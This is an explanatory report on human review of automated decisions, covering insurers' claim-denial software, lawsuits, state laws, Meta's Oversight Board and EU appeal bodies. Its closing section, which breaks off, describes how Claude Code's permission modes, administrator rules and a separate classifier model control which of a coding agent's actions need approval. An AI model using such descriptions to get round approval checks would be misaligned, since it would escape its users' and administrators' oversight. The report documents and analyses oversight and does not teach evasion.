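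The distinction helps with the hiring experiments. If the reviewer's legal role is to detect racial bias, a manager sees too few decisions to do it, and an analyst with a year's results would be better placed. If the role is to notice that an unusual career has prepared a candidate well, the manager should be reading individual applications. California's law on dismissals comes close to this approach, because it requires the reviewer to corroborate the software's output and specifies what happens if they can't. Article 14 of the EU AI Act largely leaves the choice of role to the operator.

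Defining reviewers' roles more precisely would not solve everything. An operator can write "corrects errors" in a job description and still allow the reviewer only 20 seconds per case. A legislature may also want the same person to fill several roles, which can conflict. For example, slowing a decision down may give a jobseeker a fairer hearing but leave her without money for another fortnight.

### In defence of the individual reviewer

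Supporters of individual review value it for more than accuracy. *Better together* (Corrêa et al., 2025), which examines the link between oversight and fairness in the EU AI Act, cites earlier research claiming that reviewers can reduce bias and error, and that oversight creates accountability by assigning it to identifiable people. On the second view, a reviewer has some value even if she seldom changes an outcome, because a claimant or a court can ask her to explain it. That value depends on her having understood the case, since a manager who only glanced at a red label could not explain the outcome beyond citing the label.

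Another argument concerns cases that no rule anticipated. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, studied lending and considers human judgement indispensable when an application is ambiguous. Green himself acknowledges Reuben Binns's philosophical argument that justice to an individual requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. A woman whose income fell because she was caring for a dying parent may want a lender to consider that fact, regardless of what share of similar borrowers repaid. A loan officer won't necessarily give her a better answer than a formula would, since the officer may overreact to irrelevant details as the bail judges did, but a formula can't take into account a reason it has no field for.

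De-Arteaga and colleagues offer the most practical defence of human review. Any software can break after an agency has approved it, and the fault in Allegheny arose from live data, so a test on historical records might not have revealed it. Staff who could still make the decision themselves limited the damage before anyone knew about the fault. If the county had automated the decision, calls with wrongly low scores might have gone uninvestigated until somebody checked the software. An agency that followed Green's procedure would therefore still have reason to keep staff who can make the decision, and to have them sometimes decide cases without seeing a score.

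## Health insurers: claims denied in batches and review left to appeals

Allegheny County's hotline staff could catch wrong scores because they could open a family's records. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of refusals without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The refusals did carry a doctor's signature, but a patient who wanted somebody to read the file had to appeal.

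### Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses

In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system after an investigation with The Capitol Forum. The software compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the diagnosis doesn't match, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

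According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so these figures do not give a refusal rate.

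Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. This is true of the treatment already given, but the patient may still get the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, owed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, because Cigna considered the test medically unnecessary.

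According to Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, a denial handled in the usual way by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim. PxDx made denials cheap too. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It had previously paid for every such test without review. Cigna expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it added the test. According to the former employees, nobody read the files under either policy, but Cigna now refused these claims by default instead of paying them.

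### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, Courthouse News reported. He let some plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had competed unfairly under California law. He rejected the reading that Cigna could satisfy the plan simply because "a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicted with the plan's plain language. His reasoning resembles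 that of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which found that Uber's human reviewers had a largely symbolic role.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable they proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the plaintiffs would ask to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October, and the argument over that request would last until March 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

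### UnitedHealth's estimate of recovery time

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. A patient leaving hospital after a fall may need several weeks in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for that care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long the patient will stay there.

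Patients and the estates of deceased patients allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgment. They claim that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth has denied these allegations from the start, and did so again in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

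According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only a group of about 122 doctors can deny it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators refer a case to one of these doctors when they can't establish that care is medically necessary, and that the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

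Even on this account, the software helps select cases. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although they have the final say on the dates. If the tool predicts 14 days for a woman who needs 25, a coordinator may review her case, and perhaps refer it to a doctor, earlier than if it had predicted 25. The doctor may then judge her case properly, but a patient whose predicted stay is too long might not be reviewed until later. The tool can therefore affect who risks losing coverage without making any decision itself.

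In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept two claims based on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In both lawsuits, the judges have looked at what the insurer wrote in its plan documents about who decides. An insurer could reword such a promise in future contracts, but it would still have to obey any law that requires a doctor.

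The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The company must hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. It doesn't have to produce the tool's source code or rules. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to look closely at the tool, but it doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong or that the tool caused them.

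In the latest ruling, a procedural *Minute Entry* (2026) dated 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The plaintiffs had argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company was raising its new defence, about approved insurance rates, more than a year too late.

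### What a reversal rate leaves out

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, a widely repeated figure from which the plaintiffs conclude that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They plead the reversal figure "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet proved it. UnitedHealth denies it.

The second is that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. This figure comes from a study of 2021 plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance, and not from Medicare Advantage. PBS News Hour reported the same share and a total of more than 49 million denials. Medicare Advantage patients may appeal far more often. The chair of a congressional committee, quoted by ProPublica in May 2023, said that Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation,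 the insurer's approval before treatment, and won about 80% of those appeals.

Whatever the true figures are, the reversal rate among appealed denials can differ from the error rate among all denials. Suppose two insurers each deny 10,000 claims, and at each insurer 5% of the patients appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed. Assume for simplicity that every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
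|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 500 | 500 |
| Reversed on appeal | 400 | 400 |
| Denials not appealed | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Wrong among those not appealed | 475 (5%) | 5,700 (60%) |
| Wrong among all denials | 875 (8.75%) | 6,100 (61%) |

The appeal records are identical, but insurer B has made about seven times as many wrong denials. If a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and q the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, the overall error rate is

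ar + (1 − a)q.

Appeals data show how many denials are appealed and how many of those are reversed, but not how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If 5% of denials are appealed and 80% of those are reversed, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. With the complaint's figures of 0.2% and 90%, the range is 0.18% to 99.98%.

The share of appeals that succeed probably differs from the share of all denials that are wrong. Someone whose insurer has made an obvious mistake is more likely to appeal, and more likely to find a doctor willing to help. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 denials are wrong, and 10% of the wrongly denied patients appeal but only 0.5% of the others do. That produces 200 justified appeals and 40 unjustified ones. If only the justified appeals succeed, the success rate is 83%, although only 20% of the denials were wrong. Illness may have the opposite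 effect, because the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal.

Appeals can also reach the wrong answer. Van Terheyden first appealed within Cigna. A second doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary. If Van Terheyden had given up after the first appeal, Cigna's refusal would have counted as correct in the statistics. Conversely, some reversals rest on medical records that the first reviewer never received.

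A random audit of unappealed denials would estimate q. Independent doctors reviewing 200 files from each insurer would expect to find about 10 wrong denials at insurer A and 120 at insurer B.

### Who sets the terms of an appeal

Insurers influence how many patients appeal because they write the refusal letters and decide how much to explain. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's staff refused requests for nH Predict reports, saying the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. A patient who knew that the refusal followed an estimate of 14 days could ask her doctor to explain why she was recovering more slowly than most people.

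Federal rules limit what insurers can do when they end coverage for Medicare Advantage patients in nursing facilities. The rules prescribe the form of the notice and require the facility to deliver it at least two days before coverage ends. A patient who wants a fast independent review must normally ask for it by noon on the day before coverage ends. The patient may therefore have about a day to understand the notice and decide what to do.

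A patient who loses her appeal may have to pay for the days she stayed while it was under way. UnitedHealth acknowledges that appeals were filed for Gene Lokken, who had broken his leg and ankle, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

An insurer may also profit from a mistaken refusal even if every appeal succeeds. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 890 appeals a year from its 17,800 refusals of the nerve test. If all of them succeeded, Cigna would give back about $120,000 of its $2.4 million saving. If each appeal also cost $300 to process, Cigna would spend another $267,000 and still keep about $2 million. This doesn't prove that Cigna knowingly refused valid claims, but losing appeals would give it little financial reason to correct a faulty list.

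### California's SB 1120 and later state laws

California responded with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025. Under the act, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

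Insurers may still use software to help with reviews, but it must account for the individual patient and may not rely only on group data. State regulators may inspect the tools. A director who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would clearly not comply, since nobody can consider 50 medical histories in that time. But the Act sets no minimum review time, so it is harder to say whether a doctor who spent 40 seconds on each file would comply.

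At least four other states passed related laws in 2025.

| State and law | In force from | Rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary |
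| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment |

Nebraska's rule is worded like the "solely automated" test in European law, and an insurer may be able to satisfy it by having a doctor add a second reason for the refusal. Arizona's rule focuses on what the doctor does, and would apply even if an insurer argued, as Cigna does, that its system is not an algorithm.

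Many patients fall outside all five laws. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. The federal law ERISA generally prevents states from regulating these plans, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Federal law also overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not normally help UnitedHealth's Medicare patients in California.

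### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review a case before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2024 the rules have also made explicit that insurers must base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied this to tools like nH Predict in a memo to insurers in February 2024. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition. The memo permits the use UnitedHealth describes and rules out the one the plaintiffs allege, so the dispute is mainly about what naviHealth's staff did.

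CMS has since brought AI-supported review into traditional Medicare, which had required prior authorisation for relatively few services. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS planned to run it until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to check requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements.

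A provider whose request fails can correct and resubmit it as often as necessary. Providers can also skip prior authorisation, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The pilot's design lets CMS exempt providers whose requests almost always meet the requirements, so a provider's record can also determine whether anyone checks a case.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary care, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. Software cannot refuse care alone, because a clinician must confirm each refusal. But the clinician is not independent, because they work for a company that generally earns more when refusals save money.

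### Requiring a human only for refusals

SB 1120, the Medicare rules and WISeR all require a person to make or review refusals but allow software a much larger part in approvals. IRCC's visa software in Canada works similarly. The argument for treating refusals and approvals differently is that a patient wrongly refused rehabilitation may go home unable to climb the stairs, while a patient wrongly approved usually receives care that her own doctor recommended. Fast approvals also spare patients a wait and leave reviewers more time for disputed cases.

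The rule also makes refusing claims more expensive, which can protect patients with small claims. If each of Cigna's 17,800 nerve-test refusals had cost $300 to review, the total would have been $5.3 million, more than twice the expected saving. Cigna would probably have kept paying for the tests. Patients who needed them would have benefited, but other members would have paid, through their premiums, for tests that helped nobody. Muney defends PxDx by arguing that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unneeded care.

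Unneeded care can also hurt the patient. If software wrongly approves an operation on an arthritic knee, the patient faces the risks of surgery with little chance of benefit, and has no reason to appeal. The insurer won't learn of the mistake from its reviewers, because they see only proposed refusals. The reviewers may also become quick to agree with those refusals, as people often do when time is short and most of the software's suggestions look right. To find wrong approvals, the insurer would need to audit a random sample of decisions that includes approvals.

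## Meta's Oversight Board and the EU's outside review of content moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to create an outside reviewer for its users in 2020, whereas American patients can often take an insurer's refusal to an outside reviewer because the law gives them that right. Its Oversight Board, whose members include academics, lawyers and journalists, can order Meta to restore or remove a post. EU law has since added other outside reviewers, and Meta does not control what they may examine.

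### From an automated removal to the Board

In a 2024 white paper, the Board wrote that machines now make most content moderation decisions. One of its first cases arose in October 2020, when Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms. The software detected nipples in the photographs but missed the Portuguese words that explained why they were there.

An appeal against a removal now goes through these steps:

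1. The user appeals to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision and the decision is eligible, Meta issues a reference number. Nobody can appeal to the Board without one, according to the Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
2. The user has 15 days to submit the case and can explain in writing why Meta was wrong.
3. The Board's staff draw up a shortlist. Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024), Meta's lawyers then check the list and may strike out ineligible cases. The staff keep statistics on these exclusions.
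4. A committee of Board members chooses cases from those that remain, and a panel of five decides each one.

Meta screens cases twice before any Board member votes on which to take. It can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult, though the Board may decline them. Once the Board rules, Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so would break the law.

In the breast cancer case, Facebook (as Meta was then called) restored the post after the Board selected the appeal, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board heard the case anyway. It recommended that Facebook tell users when software had removed their posts and let them appeal to a human. It also asked for continuous checks of a representative sample of automated removals.

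### What users may appeal, and who can change the list

The Board's bylaws, in the June 2025 edition published by the Oversight Board (2025), set out what it can review.

| | Users may appeal | Users may not appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Individual posts, photos, videos and comments | Marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook Dating, private messages, spam |
| Decisions | Removing a post for breaking Meta's rules, or leaving it up | Decisions on intellectual property or made to meet a legal obligation |
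| Services | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct, Oculus |

The Board also cannot review illegal content if a ruling to allow it could lead to prosecution or government action against Meta or the Board's members. This exclusion is reasonable, but it matters most in countries whose governments punish speech, where users may most need an outside reviewer.

Some of these limits depend on how Meta classifies a post. If its software wrongly treats a campaigner's repeated posts as spam, for instance, the exclusion for spam could prevent her from appealing. A person must also have an active Facebook or Instagram account to appeal, so someone who has lost their only account cannot use this route.

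When the Board opened, users could appeal only removals. Rosen (2021), in *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*, announced that they could also challenge a decision to leave someone else's post up. Meta says that the Board's scope will later include groups, pages, events and advertisements.

Facebook wrote the Oversight Board's first bylaws before appointing any members. In a press call transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), the company said it wanted the Board to start hearing cases soon and did not think it fair to make members spend their first months writing rules.

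Meta can still amend the article on user appeals without a vote by the Board's members. It must consult the Board and get the consent of the trustees who serve as managers and oversee the Board's budget. Meta selects these trustees, although they are supposed to be independent, and they may not withhold consent unreasonably. The list of exclusions is better protected, because two-thirds of the Board must agree before Meta can add an exclusion that removes an authority the Board already has.

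Meta also funds the Board through irrevocable grants, so it cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to renew the funding. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta considered abandoning the Board before committing another $13 million, enough to keep it running through at least 2028.

### What Meta has to hand over

For every case the Board selects, Meta must supply the post, its location, and basic information about the person who posted or reported it. Meta must also provide the history of the case and explain which policy it applied and why. This list does not include the software's confidence score or the threshold that triggered a removal.

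The Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) lets it request further information "reasonably required" for its deliberations. But Meta helps decide what the Board needs to know, because the bylaws let the company refuse a request if it determines that the information is not reasonably required, is not technically feasible to provide, or raises legal, privacy or safety concerns.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

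The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, all but eight of them from users, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. Some decisions cover more than one post, but a user's chance of getting a ruling is still tiny. In 31 of the 65, the Board used a short procedure for cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

Appeals were also uneven across regions, with 33% coming from the United States and Canada and 3% from Sub-Saharan Africa. This could reflect who uses Meta's services, who knows about the Board, or where Meta makes more mistakes.

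The Board cannot correct errors on this scale and does not try to. It looks for cases that raise wider issues. For 2026, the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists appeals by two users against the removal of graphic videos from Iran that they had posted to raise awareness. Because appeals are a biased sample and the Board selects cases for their importance, its rulings can't show how often Meta's software is wrong.

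After a ruling, Meta must look for identical posts in a similar context and apply the ruling to them if it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board also makes non-binding recommendations. It had made 317 by August 2025, and counted 74% as implemented, in progress or covering work that Meta said it already did. Social Media Today overstated this by reporting a similar share as "implemented". Published information confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations (19%) and partly implemented another 47.

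### Cross-check

In 2021, the Board learned from a newspaper how many people Facebook had placed under special moderation rules. The programme, called cross-check, used lists of users that included politicians, celebrities, news organisations and business partners. When software or a moderator decided that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. Facebook usually removed an ordinary user's post immediately.

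Meta said it wanted to avoid mistaken removals where they would do the most damage. It later told the Board that it made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, and deleting a health minister's warning during an epidemic is worse than deleting a holiday photo. An extra check for some posts is easy to defend. The dispute was over whose posts received it, what happened to harmful posts in the meantime, and how much Facebook told the Board.

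In January 2021, Facebook referred its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts to the Board and asked how it should treat political leaders. Facebook did not mention cross-check, and the Board learned of the programme only after asking whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. In its ruling that May, the Board told Facebook to explain how it selected accounts for cross-check and to report the programme's error rates. Facebook replied that it could not feasibly track this information and that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions".

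In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that Facebook had exempted some of them from enforcement. The newspaper relied on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

The following month, the Board said publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Some relevant information had been missing and some incomplete, and the Board called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable. Facebook conceded that it should not have used the phrase "small number of decisions". It said the number seemed small to teams that handled millions of decisions a day, but accepted that the wording could mislead.

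Facebook may have sincerely thought the number was small, since 5.8 million people were only about 0.2% of its users. But the Board could not judge that without knowing the figure. Its formal right to request information had not been enough, because it did not know what to ask for. Outside evaluators of AI companies can face the same difficulty.

Facebook then asked the Board for an opinion on cross-check and agreed to provide the documents behind the newspaper's report. The Board published its opinion in December 2022. It found that:

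- the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to advance Meta's stated commitment to human rights;
- Meta took more than five days on average to decide about posts from listed users, and harmful posts could spread in the meantime;
- Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

Without figures on accuracy, neither the Board nor Meta could say whether the extra review worked. By then, Meta had also begun giving extra review to some posts by people who were not on any list. Software chose these posts by factors such as topic, likely reach and the probability that removing them would be a mistake. This rule was fairer in principle, because it could benefit unknown activists as well as film stars.

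The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate users whose speech matters for human rights from those who matter commercially, and to publish the criteria for inclusion. It also wanted Meta to hide posts that appeared seriously harmful until it had reviewed them, and to publicly mark the accounts of some listed users, including business partners and politicians.

In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the recommendations in full or in part. It declined to mark accounts publicly, partly because this could make them targets. The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half and cleared the backlog of posts from cross-check users. Both are improvements, but shortening the list does not establish that the right people are on it.

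### Review required by EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms in the EU, has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Meta cannot amend the DSA's list of reviewable decisions. Three of the act's articles give users a way to take an automated decision to a human.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to send users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, stops them from earning money from it, or suspends their account. The platform must identify the rule and facts it relied on, disclose whether it used software to find the content or make the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision. Platforms must also send these statements to a public database, though they fill in the entries themselves.

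Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone, though it can still fully automate the initial removal. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the quality of the human review depends largely on what the staff member does, since the DSA sets no minimum time for considering a complaint.

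Meta's reviewers have also had little information about the appeals they decide. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. A reviewer who sees only a violent video may not realise that the user posted it to document a crime.

Meta has promised to make illegal content easier to report, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. They will also be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from 11 to 20. The commitments became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry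 them out. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* reports that the commitments spared Meta a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith and generally pays its fees, but does not have to follow its decision. The Oversight Board hears far fewer cases, but its rulings bind Meta.

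### Disputes without the disputed post

Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, handles disputes about Meta's services, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It checks whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. It asks the platform for the disputed post or, if an account was suspended, the last post that led to the suspension. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may find for the user by default.

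From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which it could accept. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject of the dispute | Accepted disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
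| Post left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Across all types, the centre made 10,285 decisions. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overruled the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In the other 7,378 it never received the content and decided for the user by default. Users won 88% of decisions if defaults are included, but a default shows only that the platform did not cooperate, and the suspended user may well have broken the rules.

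The gap was largest for account suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, sent only the text of the user's profile, or wrongly claimed that bans for repeated violations fell outside Article 21. Even with full cooperation, reviewers could not tell from the last post whether earlier penalties on the same account were justified.

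The 35% figure for suspensions is therefore a poor guide to Meta's error rate. The cases with content may have been the easiest to document, or those in which the platforms were most confident. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* adds some evidence of mistakes, since Meta often reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases. Those users had a journalist's help, so they are no more representative.

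Disputes about posts left up can reveal decisions that no human made. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, most of which had escaped the platforms' automated filters or had not been assessed at all. The centre found that 84% of the posts whose content it reviewed broke the platform's rules. digiQ chose the posts because it thought they were hateful, so the figure does not represent Slovak posts in general, but it suggests that the filters were missing a recognisable type of abuse.

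Winning a dispute usually changed little. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar organisations, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Individual users sometimes did better. A Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it the following March.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives newer figures for October 2025 to September 2026, which overlap with the earlier ones by six months. The centre received 43,000 disputes and overruled platforms in 74% of the cases it could review. This does not necessarily mean that moderation got worse, because fraud became the most common subject between April and September, and the centre had overruled platforms especially often in its early fraud cases. Google, which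 owns YouTube, supplied two items in response to more than 850 requests.

### What has changed since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would focus on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud. Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. It also raised the level of confidence its systems needed to remove a post, relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and stopped using independent fact-checkers in the United States.

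These changes left the Board's formal list of appealable decisions largely intact but affected which decisions are made in the first place. With fewer posts removed, fewer users have a removal to appeal. Someone who wants to appeal a decision to leave a post up must first have reported the post. If members of a closed group share racist jokes and nobody reports them, there may be no decision for an outsider to review. In the screening systems described earlier, a human reviews cases below the confidence threshold, whereas on Facebook a post below the threshold may simply stay up.

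The new policies also affect the outcome of appeals, because the Board applies Meta's rules. A user who would once have persuaded the Board to remove an insult may now lose because Meta allows the insult. But the Board also considers human rights, and in April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, alongside 11 decisions that were the first to reflect them, according to MLex's *Meta’s policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says*.

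The bylaws still provide for a future right to appeal over posts that fact-checkers rate false. Users had not yet received this right when Meta replaced those ratings in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) records that the Board agreed to advise Meta on introducing the notes in other countries.

The Board has begun to review account bans. Until 2026 it took appeals about individual posts but not about penalties on accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). In the first case, which Meta referred, the Board upheld the company's decision to disable an Instagram account with 70,000 followers after threats against a journalist.

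Meta had chosen a case involving a serious violation. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*, however, many of the more than 750 public comments described bans with no explanation, no appeal and apparently no human involved. The Board addressed these complaints, although the case did not require it to. It suggested that Meta let banned users explain themselves in writing, include bans in its transparency reports, and tell users when AI had been used in penalising their accounts.

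## AI agents: which actions need approval, and what outside investigators see

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, for instance to edit files, run commands or send messages. A coding agent can ask its user for approval before it acts, whereas a banned Instagram user learns of the ban after it has taken effect. A programmer using a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. The agent's supplier, the employer's administrator and the user each choose some of the actions that need approval. Increasingly, a second AI model judges many of the other actions.

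### Who sets the permissions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes.

| Mode | What the agent may normally do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read the project's files and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also create, edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the project and propose changes, but edit nothing until the user approves the plan |
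| Auto | Whatever the rules or a second model allow |
| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode allows or somebody approved beforehand; it refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

The supplier sets the mode a session starts in unless someone else does. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview that users had to switch on (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for several subscription plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, though sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it.

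An employer's administrator can switch off the auto and bypass modes using settings that Anthropic says users cannot override. The administrator can also write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. For example, a bank could forbid its programmers' agents from running a certain command in any mode, and require a prompt before an agent uploads code to a shared repository. It could also list its trusted servers and repositories for the second model, so that the model stops blocking routine work.

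Users also write rules, and these can make a strict mode much less strict. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Someone with a rule like that may see few prompts even in Manual mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so switching to it can mean more checking for these users.

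### A second model in the user's place

In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the rules. It normally stops what they forbid, runs what they allow and asks the user where they require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else.
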